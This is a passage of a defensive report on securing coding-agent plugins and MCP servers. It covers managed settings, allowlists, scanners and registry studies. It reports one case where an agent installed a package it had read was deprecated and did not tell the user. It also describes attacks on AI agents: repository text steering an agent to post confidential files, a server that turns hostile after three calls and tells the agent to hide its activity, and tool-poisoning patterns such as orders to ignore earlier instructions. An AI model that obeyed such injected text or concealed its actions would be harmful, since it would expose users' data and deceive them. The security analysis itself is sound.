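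The skills had about 145 agents each on average, so none was an especially valuable target by itself. But they all had a dead link, and one company that knew how to look for dead links could take over all 925. If each skill had an independent 1 per cent chance of a takeover, nobody would expect the same party to take over 925 of them. Attackers look for a weakness and then try it everywhere, so skills from unrelated publishers are much more likely to fail together than they would be if their risks were independent.

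### The case for central distribution

Developers who can't get a plugin from their administrators will probably find one elsewhere, so a company without a managed catalogue often ends up with many plugins that nobody there has examined or knows about. The Hacker News makes a similar point after describing AIR's test, and recommends that companies first find out what is already installed and then route new skills through a single source they control.

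A single review can also be much more thorough. If 2,000 developers each spent ten minutes reading a plugin before installing it, the company would pay for 333 hours of work, most of it by people who don't know what to look for. Two specialists could each spend a week on it and use less than a quarter of that time. They could also check details that a hurried developer would probably skip, such as who owns the code. OX could identify a source owner for only 70 per cent of MCP servers, compared with 93 per cent of npm packages, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A company could make it policy to refuse servers with no identifiable owner.

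The same OX study offers some support for checking plugins before they enter a catalogue. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 82 per cent of the malicious plugins OX found were already malicious in the first version it observed. If that is typical, a check at entry could stop most of them, and only a minority turn malicious later. But OX could count only what it detected, and such figures may omit a skill like AIR's, whose files never change because the harmful part is on a web page. The first version OX observed may also not be the first one users installed.

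Central distribution also helps after an attack. When news of the skills.sh campaign broke, a company with a complete inventory could have looked up which of its developers had the affected skills, instead of asking 2,000 people to check their own laptops and hoping they all did. The faster a company finds and removes a bad plugin, the less the attacker can do with it. The calculation above leaves out this advantage because it counts only how many people an attack reaches.

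### The case against it

The simplest objection is that a plugin's popularity attracts attackers, which can cancel out the benefit of vetting. In the example, the administrators reduce the yearly risk of compromise from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent. An attacker who knows that one plugin runs on 2,000 laptops may spend much more effort on it than on a plugin with a single user. If this makes a compromise five times as likely, the risk returns to 1 per cent. The company's average loss is then the same as before, but the danger is greater because one compromise can affect all 2,000 laptops at once.

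Nobody has good data on how strong this effect is for plugins. It should be stronger for a public catalogue than for one company's internal list, because a public catalogue is visible and has many more users. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, will soon offer a large example. Its open-source agent platform, DeepSeek Harness, had 1.54 million daily users on 4 November 2026, up from about 271,000 at the end of September. Exame's *DeepSeek Harness chega a 1,54 milhão de usuários por dia* (2026) reports that the community has built about 35,000 extensions and that roughly 60 per cent of active users have created or installed at least one, which implies more than 900,000 people. These figures are DeepSeek's own.

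DeepSeek now plans an official store for these extensions. It has given no launch date, and Amplifying's *DeepSeek Harness* lists the details of participation as pending. The store could be an improvement if DeepSeek rejects bad extensions. But spending one hour reviewing each of the 35,000 existing extensions would take one full-time employee nearly 20 years, not counting updates. DeepSeek will presumably have to automate most of the checking or list only a small selection. If it does neither, users may assume that extensions in an "official" store have been checked when DeepSeek doesn't have the staff to check them.

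The last objection is that people stop checking once they believe somebody else has done it. AIR's test suggests this, since the stars were for the repository and not the new skill, but it didn't measure how many people relied on them. OX ran a small experiment on a related habit with Claude Code and an older model, Haiku 3.5. A malicious server asked to read a harmless file, and the user chose to always allow this. The server then requested a file of a kind that often contains passwords and got it without another prompt. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic replied that this was the documented behaviour. As with trusted folders, a company's approval of a plugin can extend to future versions.

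Complacency matters because a widely used plugin has many users who could report a problem. If each of the 2,000 developers had a 1-in-500 chance of noticing and reporting something odd about a compromised plugin, there would be a 98 per cent chance that at least one of them did, and that one report could protect everybody. If the company's approval made developers less alert and cut each one's chance to 1 in 5,000, the chance of at least one report would fall to 33 per cent.

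## What can central policy allow, block and remove?

The managed settings are the only link between the tracker plugin's author and the laptops that the example company's administrators control. An organisation deploys these settings to every developer's machine, and a developer's own configuration can't override them. The administrators can use them to require the tracker plugin, refuse other marketplaces and limit which MCP servers may start. Each coding agent has its own managed settings. Anthropic documents Claude Code's in detail, including many of the cases in which they don't apply.

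### How a policy reaches a laptop

Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence* lists five levels of Claude Code settings, from highest priority to lowest: managed settings, command-line options, the developer's private settings for the project, the project's shared settings and the developer's general settings. If a repository's shared file turns the tracker plugin off and the managed settings turn it on, the plugin stays on.

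Developers can get around an administrator's allowlist of MCP servers by adding entries in their own settings. Administrators can prevent this by also setting `allowManagedMcpServersOnly`, which makes Claude Code ignore everyone else's allowlist entries.

Administrators can deliver the policy as a file in a system directory, through the device-management software that companies use to configure laptops, or from Anthropic's servers through the claude.ai console. The delivery method affects which sessions the policy covers, according to Anthropic's page on managed settings. Some of those sessions are in Cowork, a feature of Anthropic's desktop app that runs on Claude Code.

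| Where Claude Code runs | Policy stored on the laptop | Policy from the console |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal, editor extensions and the desktop app's Code tab | Applies | Applies |
| Cloud session hosted by Anthropic | Doesn't apply | Applies |
| Cowork directly on the laptop | Applies | Doesn't apply |
| Cowork in a full virtual machine or on Anthropic's machines | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |

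Even in the terminal, the console policy may not apply to a session that uses a different model provider. As an extra safeguard in Cowork, claude.ai itself checks the console's marketplace lists when somebody adds a marketplace from a git repository.

A company that uses both cloud sessions and Cowork therefore needs a policy in both places, but by default Claude Code doesn't combine them. It uses the highest-ranked source that sets anything, starting with the console, and ignores most of what the others contain. Suppose the example company keeps its whole policy in a file on each laptop, and a colleague later uses the console to choose a default model. Claude Code would then follow the console policy and stop enforcing the file's list of permitted marketplaces. It would show no warning, although its `/status` command shows the skipped source. Recent versions would still enforce the lock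 on MCP servers, because they read that setting from every source that administrators control. Administrators can avoid the problem by setting `managedSourcesBehavior` to `merge` in the highest-ranked source.

If the policy file isn't valid JSON, Claude Code won't start, and somebody will notice within minutes. But if the operating system denies Claude Code access to the file and there is no other policy, sessions start without a policy. Before version 2.1.277, a single invalid entry in the list of permitted marketplaces made Claude Code discard the whole list. Administrators should therefore test a new policy on one laptop by attempting something it forbids before they deploy it to 2,000.

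A developer with administrator rights on their own laptop can also edit the policy file. Device-management software can restore it on a schedule, but the developer's version applies until then.

### What the policy can contain

The `strictKnownMarketplaces` setting lists the marketplaces from which developers may install plugins, and `enabledPlugins` turns on individual plugins. PromptArmor's *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml* describes another setting, `allowManagedHooksOnly`, which blocks hooks from users, projects and ordinary plugins but permits those from plugins that administrators require. The tracker plugin's hook would therefore still run, even if the plugin's author turned hostile.

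Anthropic offers three ways to control MCP servers. `managed-mcp.json` deploys a fixed set, `managedMcpServers` provides servers alongside those that developers add, and allow and deny lists filter what developers configure. The fixed set is the strictest. According to StackOne, which quotes Anthropic's documentation from June 2026, it also excludes servers that come with plugins, and an empty set disables MCP entirely. To use a fixed set, the example company would have to move the tracker server from its plugin into `managed-mcp.json` and deploy that file outside the console, where Anthropic doesn't support it.

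An allowlist suits the company better. It only permits servers and doesn't install them, as eesel AI's *Claude Code admin controls* points out, but here the plugin does the installing. Suppose the company runs its own marketplace and its own copy of the npm package index. A small policy could look like this:

```json
{
  "extraKnownMarketplaces": {
    "company-plugins": {
      "source": { "source": "github", "repo": "example-co/plugins" }
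    }
  },
  "strictKnownMarketplaces": [
    { "source": "github", "repo": "example-co/plugins" }
  ],
  "enabledPlugins": { "tracker@company-plugins": true },
  "allowManagedHooksOnly": true,
  "allowManagedMcpServersOnly": true,
  "allowedMcpServers": [
    {
      "serverCommand": [
        "npx", "--yes",
        "--registry", "https://npm.example-co.com/",
        "tracker-mcp@2.4.1"
      ]
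    }
  ]
}
```

The first setting gives Claude Code the location of the company's marketplace, and the second blocks all other marketplaces. The last one permits a single local server, and only if Claude Code starts it with exactly this command.

### Three requests under this policy

A new employee doesn't have to decide anything when they first open Claude Code. Claude Code reads the policy, registers the company's marketplace and enables the tracker plugin. The plugin's hook is allowed to run because the administrators require the plugin. Claude Code then compares the start command in the plugin's `mcp.json` with the allowlist and starts the server because every argument matches.

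So far Claude Code has only compared the text of two configuration files. It has not verified that `tracker-mcp@2.4.1` is the code the administrators reviewed, and the package's dependencies can change even when its own version number is fixed. The exact match gives the administrators some control over updates. If the author releases version 2.4.2 and updates the plugin's configuration to use it, the command no longer matches, and Claude Code blocks the server on every laptop until the administrators update the policy. This keeps out a hostile release, but it also delays security fixes.

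Next, a developer tries to add a marketplace that offers a plugin for writing release notes. Claude Code blocks this because the marketplace isn't on the list. The developer can still download the plugin's skill as a text file and copy it into their own skills folder. The sample policy restricts where plugins come from, but not what text a developer gives to the agent.

The third request comes from a repository. A developer downloads a contractor's project whose `.mcp.json` file defines a server called `tracker`. The name looks familiar, but the command would fetch a different package from the public npm index. Claude Code compares the command with the allowlist, finds no match and doesn't start the server. It would also block the entry if it pointed to a remote address, since the policy permits none.

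If the administrators had allowed any server named `tracker`, the contractor's server would have passed. The only remaining safeguard would have been the developer's own approval of the project's servers, and a developer who uses the tracker every day would probably have approved them.

### Matching by name, command and address

Claude Code's lists can identify a server in three ways, which differ greatly in what they secure.

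| Match on | What the match secures | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Servers with other names don't load | Give a hostile server the permitted name |
| Command and arguments | The host starts the listed program in the listed way | Change the package that the command downloads, or the packages it needs |
| Address | The host connects to the listed address | Take over the domain or the server behind it |

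A rule that matches servers by name can keep out one that a developer installed without knowing the policy, but whoever writes the configuration can evade the rule by changing the name. eesel AI therefore recommends matching local servers by their exact command and remote servers by their address.

Hosts also differ in which of two servers with the same name they run. In Claude Code, a project's definition takes precedence over one in the user's general configuration, according to HostTracker. Since *v3.6.1* (September 2026), Codeep, a small coding agent, has run the user's server instead, even in a trusted project, and notified the user of the clash. Codeep's rule is safer against a hostile repository, while Claude Code's makes it easier for a team to agree on one version of a server for a project.

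An approved command is safer if it also specifies where the package comes from. Without the `--registry` argument, `npx` uses the package index in the developer's npm settings, and a repository can include its own npm settings file. The approved command could then download a package from an attacker's index. The entry in JFrog's *Enforce MCP Usage in Claude Code with Managed Settings* avoids this by specifying the launcher, index and package together, and the sample policy follows the same pattern.

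A company can often check only the address of a remote server, since the operator can replace the program at any time. StackOne notes that addresses in the list may contain wildcards. An entry that permits every subdomain of a supplier's website is convenient, but it also permits a forgotten subdomain that an attacker might take over. Listing the full address is safer, but it offers no protection if the supplier lets the domain expire and someone else registers it.

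These weaknesses matter more for a denylist. An attacker can evade it by changing the blocked server's name, adding a harmless argument to its command or moving it to another address. An allowlist would still block the changed server unless its new details matched an entry.

### Copilot and Codex

GitHub (2026) introduced a marketplace allowlist for Copilot in June, as a public preview for VS Code and Copilot CLI. The setting is called `strictKnownMarketplaces`, as in Claude Code, and administrators put it in a managed `settings.json` file. Copilot downloads the settings automatically for everyone who has a licence through the company's Business or Enterprise account, so the company doesn't have to place a file on each machine. But because the policy depends on the licence, a developer who signs in with a private subscription on a company laptop may not receive it.

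OpenAI's Codex uses a file called `requirements.toml`, for which PromptArmor provides a separate template. If its developers used all three agents, the example company would therefore need to write and test three separate policies. It could block a marketplace in Claude Code and forget to block it in Codex. The Agent Plugins standard doesn't solve this, because it describes what a plugin contains and leaves permissions to the hosts. A developer can therefore move a portable plugin to an agent that has no policy more easily than the company can extend its restrictions to that agent.

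### What the policy misses

Anthropic states that managed settings apply only to Claude Code. A developer who installs another agent can connect it to any server that the agent accepts. *Your Team Already Installed Shadow MCP* (nate, 2026) describes how developers follow a server's setup guide and paste an access token into their editor's configuration, leaving the security team with no record of it. The post appeared on the blog of Zuplo, which promotes gateways as the remedy, but the description is plausible. Claude Code's policy would not reveal such a connection.

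The company can close part of this gap by checking packages before they reach a laptop. Help Net Security's *GitHub's npm package firewall can block brand-new versions before they install* (2026) describes a service that does this for npm packages. It can refuse known malware, packages with critical vulnerabilities and versions below a minimum age that the company sets. The check applies to any agent that fetches its servers through the firewall, whatever the agent's own policy. It works only where npm points to the firewall, so it doesn't cover remote servers or the many MCP servers written in Python.

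Agents can also write configuration. If a developer asks an agent to connect to GitHub, the agent may choose a package and add an entry for it to a configuration file. Claude Code's allowlist covers this case because Claude Code checks the entry when it loads the server, no matter who wrote it. However, an agent with command-line access could write the entry into another agent's configuration, or start the package directly as an ordinary program, which Claude Code doesn't treat as an MCP server. Administrators would need to restrict shell commands to prevent this.

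Developers can add their own permission rules to Claude Code unless central policy prevents it. When a developer answers a permission prompt with "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves a rule that permits the command in future. If administrators turn on `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`, Claude Code follows only the rules in the managed policy. They then have to move any prohibitions they rely on into that policy, because Claude Code ignores the ones in project files.

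Prompt injection from a repository is harder to control, because coding agents read the repository's notes, documentation and source code. Claude Code holds back some of a repository's settings until the developer trusts the folder. After that, an attacker can use a sentence in a text file to make the agent post a confidential file in a ticket through the approved tracker server. The attack requires no marketplace, plugin or new MCP server, and every comparison in the sample policy would still succeed. Administrators can forbid the agent to read certain files, which limits what it could post, but they can't list every sentence that might mislead a model.

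### Withdrawing a tool

Suppose the author of the tracker plugin reports that somebody stole their password and published a hostile version the previous evening. The administrators first need to know who has it. They have a list of the laptops that receive the managed plugin, but a developer may also have connected the same server by hand. Claude Code alone can store these connections in any project's `.mcp.json` file or in `~/.claude.json`, which holds a user's own servers and other data (Anthropic describes both). Other agents have their own files. Without an inventory, the administrators will have to search all of these files during the emergency.

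Next, the administrators can stop the tool from loading by switching the plugin off in `enabledPlugins` and adding the server's command to the denylist. According to HostTracker, a deny entry always overrides an allow entry. Current versions of Claude Code also read deny entries from every source that administrators control, so an entry in the laptop's policy file applies even when the console supplies the rest of the policy.

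Removing a server from the allowlist is a less reliable way to block it if the company deploys it through `managed-mcp.json`. Claude Code used to check those servers against the allowlist, and some administrators may have relied on this to keep a server from running. Anthropic has since removed most of these checks and warns that servers blocked this way can start after an upgrade without a prompt or notice. It recommends an explicit deny entry instead.

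Most policy changes reach open sessions without a restart, but not all at the same time. A session left open for weeks can lag behind, and a laptop that is switched off receives no changes. Administrators also cannot count on a new hook for quick clean-up, because each developer in an interactive session must first accept a hook delivered from the console.

Blocking a server also leaves its files on the laptop. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) describes a workstation at the security company Corelight where an assistant started one server 162 times in a week. Most starts reused a stored copy, and the cache held 19 builds of the same release. Even if the public index removes a hostile package within minutes, a build cached before then can stay on the laptop and run again. Administrators therefore have to delete the cached builds from every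 affected laptop, including the copies that other agents use. Removing the plugin from the marketplace does not delete them, as the skills.sh campaign showed.

Replacing stolen credentials is often the largest part of the cleanup. A local server runs with the developer's rights, so a hostile version could have copied access keys within seconds, and those keys keep working after the company deletes the server. Help Net Security's *Info-stealing malware slipped into OVHcloud CLI releases on GitHub* (2026) reports that an attacker used a developer's account at OVHcloud, a French cloud company, to add malware to five releases of a command-line tool unrelated to MCP. OVHcloud blocked the files after 94 minutes, but still told affected users to change every secret on their disks. Outside analysts could not determine which secrets the malware took because OVHcloud had deleted the files before they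 could examine them.

If each laptop at the example company held five credentials, the administrators would have to replace up to 10,000. Sharing credentials reduces the number but makes each one harder to replace. As nate points out, a company can't revoke just one copy of a key that ten people have pasted into their editors. It has to revoke the key for all ten, and their tools stop working until they have a new one.

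### Servers that nobody maintains

An abandoned MCP server may stay on laptops for years without an announced attack that would prompt the company to react. Zorz (2026), in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, reports on a study of this pattern by Glow Labs, a security company's research team, which calls it MCPhantom. The researchers examined only transcripts of real sessions in which a coding agent had installed or suggested a deprecated MCP server, meaning one whose makers advise against using it.

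In 98 per cent of these sessions, the agent appeared to have taken the package's name from the model's training data. In the other 2 per cent, the user had asked for the old package by name. These figures cover only the sessions that went wrong, so they don't show how often agents choose deprecated servers. Zorz doesn't report how many sessions the researchers examined. The study is better evidence about the cause. The pattern appeared in Claude Code, Cursor, Codex CLI and two other Anthropic products, and with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, so it isn't a fault of one agent.

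In one example, a developer asked for a GitHub server, and the agent chose an old reference server from Anthropic instead of the one that GitHub maintains. The maintainers had archived the reference servers in May 2025. Glow Labs found four high-severity flaws in them, the worst in a server that lets an agent control a web browser. An attacker who hides instructions on a web page can make the agent start any program in place of the browser. This requires only the developer's permission to browse the web. Glow Labs has seen no attacks that use the flaw, but the maintainers closed its report as out of scope and don't plan a fix.

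Ordinary security products have little to detect. The server starts through `npx`, so it isn't listed among a project's dependencies, and the flaws have no CVE entries for a scanner to find. To monitoring software on the laptop, it looks like a routine installation of a public package. GitHub's firewall would probably not help much either, because these packages are old and contain no known malware.

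Glow Labs counted more than 17.3 million npm downloads of the deprecated packages since July 2025, an average of roughly 250,000 a week. Five of the packages were among the 100 most popular MCP packages on npm. Download counts overstate the number of users, but this total shows that the packages are still in use despite being deprecated.

The owners can't always withdraw popular packages either. After a package's first 72 hours on npm, the index's unpublish policy allows removal only if no other public package depends on it, one person alone owns it and the previous week's downloads were below 300. Such limits protect projects that depend on a package. In 2016 a developer withdrew `left-pad`, a package of a few lines, and broke many projects that relied on it. But the limits also make a dangerous package harder to remove as more people install it. The owners can mark it as deprecated, which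 produces a warning but still lets `npx` install it. In one session that Glow Labs examined, the agent looked up a package, read that it was deprecated, installed it anyway and didn't tell the user.

Nadav Claude Cohen, a researcher at Glow, told Zorz that the makers of coding agents could refuse deprecated servers, including those already on laptops, but that this would help only if all of them did it. He thinks model makers are unlikely to retrain their models for this purpose, because of the cost. A fix from the package owners would protect people who keep using the old servers, but the maintainers have declined to provide one. Codeep 3.6.1 no longer offers five unmaintained servers in its catalogue, including the ones for GitHub and Slack, but users who already have them must remove them by hand.

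The example company can use its allowlist to block the old GitHub server in Claude Code without waiting for any of these parties. The block applies whether the agent or the developer chose the server, but only if somebody keeps the list up to date. A company that wrote its allowlist in early 2025 could reasonably have included Anthropic's reference server, and if nobody has revised the list since, Claude Code will still start that server.

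## What does a review find, and how long does its result hold?

An allowlist entry means only that somebody once judged a server acceptable. Administrators who rely on one need to know what the reviewers could examine and what has changed since.

### What a reviewer can inspect

Suppose the example company gives two specialists a week each to review version 2.4.1 of the tracker server. They can study it in five ways, each of which misses something.

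| What the reviewers inspect | What they can find | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Unsafe handling of input, hidden functions | Code outside the repository, including whatever a remote server runs |
| Dependencies | Packages with known flaws or no maintainer | Other versions that a later start downloads |
| Tool definitions | Instructions aimed at the model | Faults in the code, and definitions the server returns later |
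| Requested permissions | A credential with more rights than the task needs | Misuse of rights the server does need |
| Observed behaviour | Unexpected files, processes and connections | Anything that starts after the test or under a condition the test doesn't meet |

Reviewers usually learn the most from source code. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) presents a tool that traces whether text from a tool call can reach a dangerous operation, such as running a command, and then confirms the result on the running server. In a test on 130 servers with known flaws and 130 without, it raised no false alarms. It missed 10 of the flawed servers because they contained types of flaw it doesn't cover yet, such as SQL injection, where an outsider's text changes the meaning of a database query.

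Akamai's *One Is a Fluke, 3 Is a Pattern* describes that flaw in the official MCP server for Apache Doris, a widely used database. Akamai found it while reviewing about 300 official servers with its own AI-supported tool. A clean result from VIPER-MCP would not have ruled it out. Reviewers therefore need to record which kinds of flaw they looked for, not only that the server passed.

The list of dependencies can be out of date within days. Help Net Security reports that James Lagermann of Corelight found a server on an administrator's workstation that ran with 15 different sets of dependencies in five weeks, although its configuration named one fixed release. Twenty-three of its 69 packages changed, including the one that handles cryptography. The launcher didn't use the project's list of exact versions and selected versions again whenever it rebuilt the installation. Lagermann then examined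 35 servers from two vendors' catalogues and Corelight's lab, and the recommended installation for 23 could also fetch new code from a public index. A reviewer who has checked only the release number hasn't checked most of the code, though stricter pins can prevent it from changing after the review.

Tool definitions are short enough for a person to read in full, and scanners can process thousands of them, but reading them reveals little about the code behind them. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tests a Cisco scanner that reads only the tool list a server advertises. It flagged 15.9 per cent of the malicious sessions and 16.3 per cent of the others, so an alert was no better than a random guess. The scanner missed reworded instructions and any tampering that changed only the program's logic.

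That result may slightly understate the scanner's accuracy. The researchers ran it offline with its built-in text patterns, and their comparison group included sessions they call dormant or latent. Some of the false alarms may therefore have been about servers that were suspicious but did no harm in that session. Even so, the scanner can't find faults in code it doesn't read.

Permissions are easier to judge. A local server already has the developer's rights on the laptop, so the reviewers mainly look at the credentials it requires for other services. If the tracker server requires a token that can delete projects, they can refuse it or ask the author why. But the server must be able to write comments to do its job, and a hostile version could use the same right to publish a stolen file.

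### Behaviour that a short test misses

The reviewers can also run the server on an isolated machine and watch it, but what they find depends on when they start and stop watching. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes servers that posed as tools for cryptocurrency exchanges and launched malware on Windows before the agent's first tool call. Reviewers who examined only the replies to their calls could have missed the malware, but they would have had a good chance of seeing it if they had monitored the whole machine from the moment the server started.

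The text-formatting server from the Deadbugz campaign became malicious only after three tool calls. Fogel explains that it counted each client's calls separately and that its new instructions also told the agent to conceal its activity from the user. The server offered two tools, so a reviewer who read both definitions and tried each tool once would have found nothing wrong.

Pillar Security, where Fogel works, triggered the change with harmless text requests. Its researchers also found the three-call rule in the server's public source code, so in this case reading the code would have revealed what a short test did not. That was partly luck, because 17 of the campaign's 23 pull requests connected projects to a copy run by the attacker, who could have published a clean repository while running different code. Reviewers would then have had only the server's replies to examine.

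More test calls don't solve the problem, because an attacker can set the threshold at 300 calls or wait for a particular date. Fogel credits Invariant Labs with demonstrating this method in April 2025, using a harmless-looking tool that later changed its description to make an agent send out WhatsApp messages.

The maintainers who received the pull requests seem to have handled them well. One GitHub account opened all 23 within 74 minutes on 10 August 2026. When Pillar checked, the projects had closed 19 and left four open, and none had been merged through GitHub's usual mechanism. A maintainer could ask why a stranger wanted to add a text formatter to the project's configuration without knowing about the counter.

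### How far to trust a scanner

A company with many candidates can't give each one two weeks of specialist time, so it will probably start with an automated scan. Published test results for these scanners vary widely. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) tested Cisco's Skill Scanner on 80 malicious skills and 60 harmless ones. The scanner caught 73 of the malicious skills but also flagged 33 of the harmless ones. Adding a language model made both results worse, with 68 caught and 40 false alarms.

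*MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) reports almost the opposite. A local configuration of Cisco's scanner caught 6.5 per cent of the malicious skills and flagged only 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones. Both results can be right, because the two studies used different skills and different rules for what counted as an alarm. A scanner that flags anything slightly suspicious will catch more attacks and raise more false alarms.

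Suppose the example company scans 1,000 candidate skills, of which 10 are malicious. At the rates reported in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, the scanner would catch about 9 of them but also flag about 545 harmless skills, so only one alarm in 60 would be real. At the rates reported in *MaliciousSkillBench*, it would raise about four false alarms and probably catch one malicious skill or none. The company can use the sensitive setting to choose what its specialists read first, but if it automatically rejected every flagged skill, it would reject more than half of the harmless ones.

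Using several scanners helps less than one might expect, because they usually flag different skills. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compares three scanners on skills from ClawHub. Of the 35,600 skills flagged by at least one scanner, 81.9 per cent were flagged by only one, and just 468 were flagged by all three. The scanners look for different things. VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus programs, flagged 72.8 per cent of the skills that the registry had labelled malicious, while SkillSpector flagged 6.8 per cent. SkillSpector was much better at identifying skills labelled merely suspicious.

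Even a clean result from all three would not show that a skill is safe. *After the Party* (2026), which also studies skills for the OpenClaw agent, estimates that about 24 per cent of the skills that none of its three scanners flagged deserved a flag. A flag in that study usually means "suspicious", so the estimate is not a malware rate. The study's language-model scanner gave that label 22,862 times and the label "malicious" once.

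### A census of the public registry

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, tried to measure how common weaknesses are across MCP's entire public registry. In August 2026 the registry listed 21,643 servers, and Kraishan could fetch source code for 14,353 of them, about two thirds. Most of the others listed either no usable GitHub repository or one that no longer existed. Kraishan left all of these missing servers out of the analysis instead of assuming they were safe.

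The scanner searched up to 40 files in each repository for 31 text patterns covering eight kinds of weakness. Kraishan didn't run any of the servers. Because a pattern can also match harmless code, Kraishan checked 294 of the scanner's findings by hand, 42 for each of the seven kinds of weakness it reported. Kraishan also checked 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing, for a total of 414 manual labels.

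The share of findings that turn out to be real is called precision. Multiplying the raw rate by precision gives the corrected rate.

| Weakness | Servers flagged | Raw rate | Precision | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open to the network without authentication | 1,373 | 9.57% | 0.71 | 6.83% |
| Dependencies without fixed or verified versions | 425 | 2.96% | 0.93 | 2.75% |
| Fetches web addresses without checking them | 191 | 1.33% | 0.71 | 0.95% |
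| Command injection | 152 | 1.06% | 0.17 | 0.18% |
| Broader permissions than necessary | 127 | 0.88% | 0.24 | 0.21% |
| Careless handling of passwords and keys | 99 | 0.69% | 0.38 | 0.26% |
| Passes the caller's credential to another service | 98 | 0.68% | 0.79 | 0.54% |
| Tool poisoning | 0 | 0% | Not measured | None |

Command injection shows how much the correction can matter. It means that an outsider's input can become part of a command the server runs. The scanner flagged 152 servers, but only 7 of the 42 findings that Kraishan checked were real, a precision of 0.17:

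- 152 × 0.17 ≈ 26 servers with a real flaw
- 26 ÷ 14,353 ≈ 0.18 per cent of the servers scanned

The raw count was therefore about six times too high. With only 42 checks, the 95 per cent interval for the precision is wide, from 0.08 to 0.31, which would put the real number between about 12 and 47 servers.

The scanner does badly on command injection because it can detect that a program runs a command but often can't determine whether an outsider controls any part of it. Its precision is much higher for dependencies without a fixed version, because each is visible in a single line. Kraishan suggests that companies could let an automated check block a release over such a dependency, but should trace the data before asking a person to look at a possible command injection.

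Kraishan checked the same number of findings from each of the seven kinds, and 165 of the 294 were real, a pooled precision of 0.56. That figure does not represent everything the scanner flagged, because unauthenticated access was far more common than the other kinds. Weighted by the number of servers flagged, the table implies that about 68 per cent of the flags were right.

Of all servers, 15.2 per cent had at least one finding. For the kinds that Kraishan rates as high severity, the raw rate was 11.1 per cent and the corrected rate about 7.6 per cent. Nearly all of these high-severity findings come from servers that are open to the network, which accept connections from any machine that can reach them, switch authentication off or take requests from any website. If the tracker server on a developer's laptop had this fault, other computers on a café's network might be able to call it. These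 faults are mostly careless defaults, and Kraishan argues that the makers of server templates could remove many of them by changing what the templates set.

The corrected rates are minimum estimates, because the correction removes false alarms but doesn't add missed flaws. Kraishan found a real problem in 2 of the 120 files that the scanner had passed. If those files are typical of the roughly 244,000 that it didn't flag, the scanner missed something in about 4,000 of them, close to the 4,719 findings it reported. Two cases are a weak basis for this estimate. One person also made all 414 judgements, so nobody knows how often a second reviewer would have disagreed.

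### Why zero poisoned tools doesn't mean none

The scanner found no tool poisoning, probably the best-known attack on MCP, in any of the 14,353 servers. From this, Kraishan calculates an upper limit of 0.027 per cent on its prevalence. The limit applies only to overt poisoning that matches one of four text patterns, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions or to hide something from the user. An attacker can word the same order differently.

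The limit also seems too low because the poisoning patterns apply to tool definitions, and the scanner extracted definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories it had fetched. The same formula gives a limit of about 0.09 per cent when applied to only those repositories. Kraishan's manual labels don't show how well the scanner would recognise a poisoned definition, because there were no poisoning findings to check. A remote server can also send definitions that never appear in its repository.

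Still, the result is useful evidence that crude poisoning was rare in the official registry in August 2026. It doesn't rule out other attacks, because none of the eight categories is designed to find a server that simply installs malware. Help Net Security's *AI agents tricked into recommending malicious GitHub repositories* (2026) describes a campaign with more than 800 malicious repositories that posed as skills or MCP servers. The security company Island investigated the campaign and found over 600 listings for these repositories on other public AI registries.

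### Stars are a poor substitute for a review

Developers who can't review a server themselves may look at its GitHub stars. Kraishan found almost no correlation (0.008) between a server's stars and its number of findings.

Popularity has a weak protective effect. Among servers of similar age and with similar amounts of code, a server with 1,000 stars had about a fifth of the odds of a high-severity finding that a server with no stars had. But popular servers tend to have more code, which raises the odds. The most popular tenth of servers had the lowest rate of high-severity findings, at 7.5 per cent, but the rate did not fall steadily with popularity, and the highest, 18.6 per cent, was in the second-least popular tenth. All the visible signs that Kraishan tested, including a licence and recent maintenance, together explained only about 5 per cent of the variation between servers by one common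 measure.

It is also easy to acquire a small number of stars. Help Net Security mentions a malicious repository from the campaign that had 63 stars and 18 forks (copies by other users). The median server in the registry had one star, so this repository would look well established among MCP servers. It had copied the name and layout of a real project with more than 67,000 stars.

### Why published rates differ

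Published figures for the share of vulnerable MCP servers range from about 1 per cent to over 90 per cent, mostly because they measure different things. A single census could be reported as 15.2 per cent for any finding, 11.1 per cent for high-severity findings or 7.6 per cent after correction.

Hasan and colleagues reported in 2025 that 7.2 per cent of 1,899 open-source servers had general vulnerabilities. This is close to Kraishan's 7.6 per cent, but the match may be a coincidence. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) reports that Hasan and colleagues collected their servers in March 2025, before the official registry had any entries. They also used a different scanner and a different list of flaws. Kraishan argues that raw rates can't be compared unless researchers have measured how often their scanners are wrong.

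The disagreement about tool poisoning is much larger. The 5.5 per cent rate that Huang and colleagues cite is also for 1,899 open-source servers and apparently comes from the same study. At that rate, Kraishan's scanner should have found nearly 800 poisoned servers, so chance can't explain why it found none. Either the two populations were very different or, more likely, the scanners used different criteria for a poisoned definition. To find out, someone would have to run both scanners on the same servers and check the results by hand.

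Researchers can also contact live servers instead of reading code. In *Exposed by Design* (2026), 91.8 per cent of the servers tested had no OAuth sign-in, about ten times Kraishan's raw rate for missing authentication. But the 2026 study looked at servers on the open internet, whereas many servers in the registry run on the user's own machine and need no sign-in. Some of the servers without OAuth may also have used another kind of key or offered only public data. When the researchers checked again about 72 hours later, 41.6 per cent of the servers had disappeared.

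Akamai found flaws in three projects among about 300 official servers, or about 1 per cent. It counted only flaws in how servers communicate with the databases and services behind them, and it did not estimate how many exist in total. The example company can't apply any of these percentages to its tracker server without checking which flaws the researchers looked for and in what kind of server.

### When an approved tool turns hostile

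Even a perfect review describes the server only as it was when it was reviewed. Drift is any later change, harmless or hostile, in a tool or in what it advertises. A rug pull is a hostile change to a tool that users have already approved.

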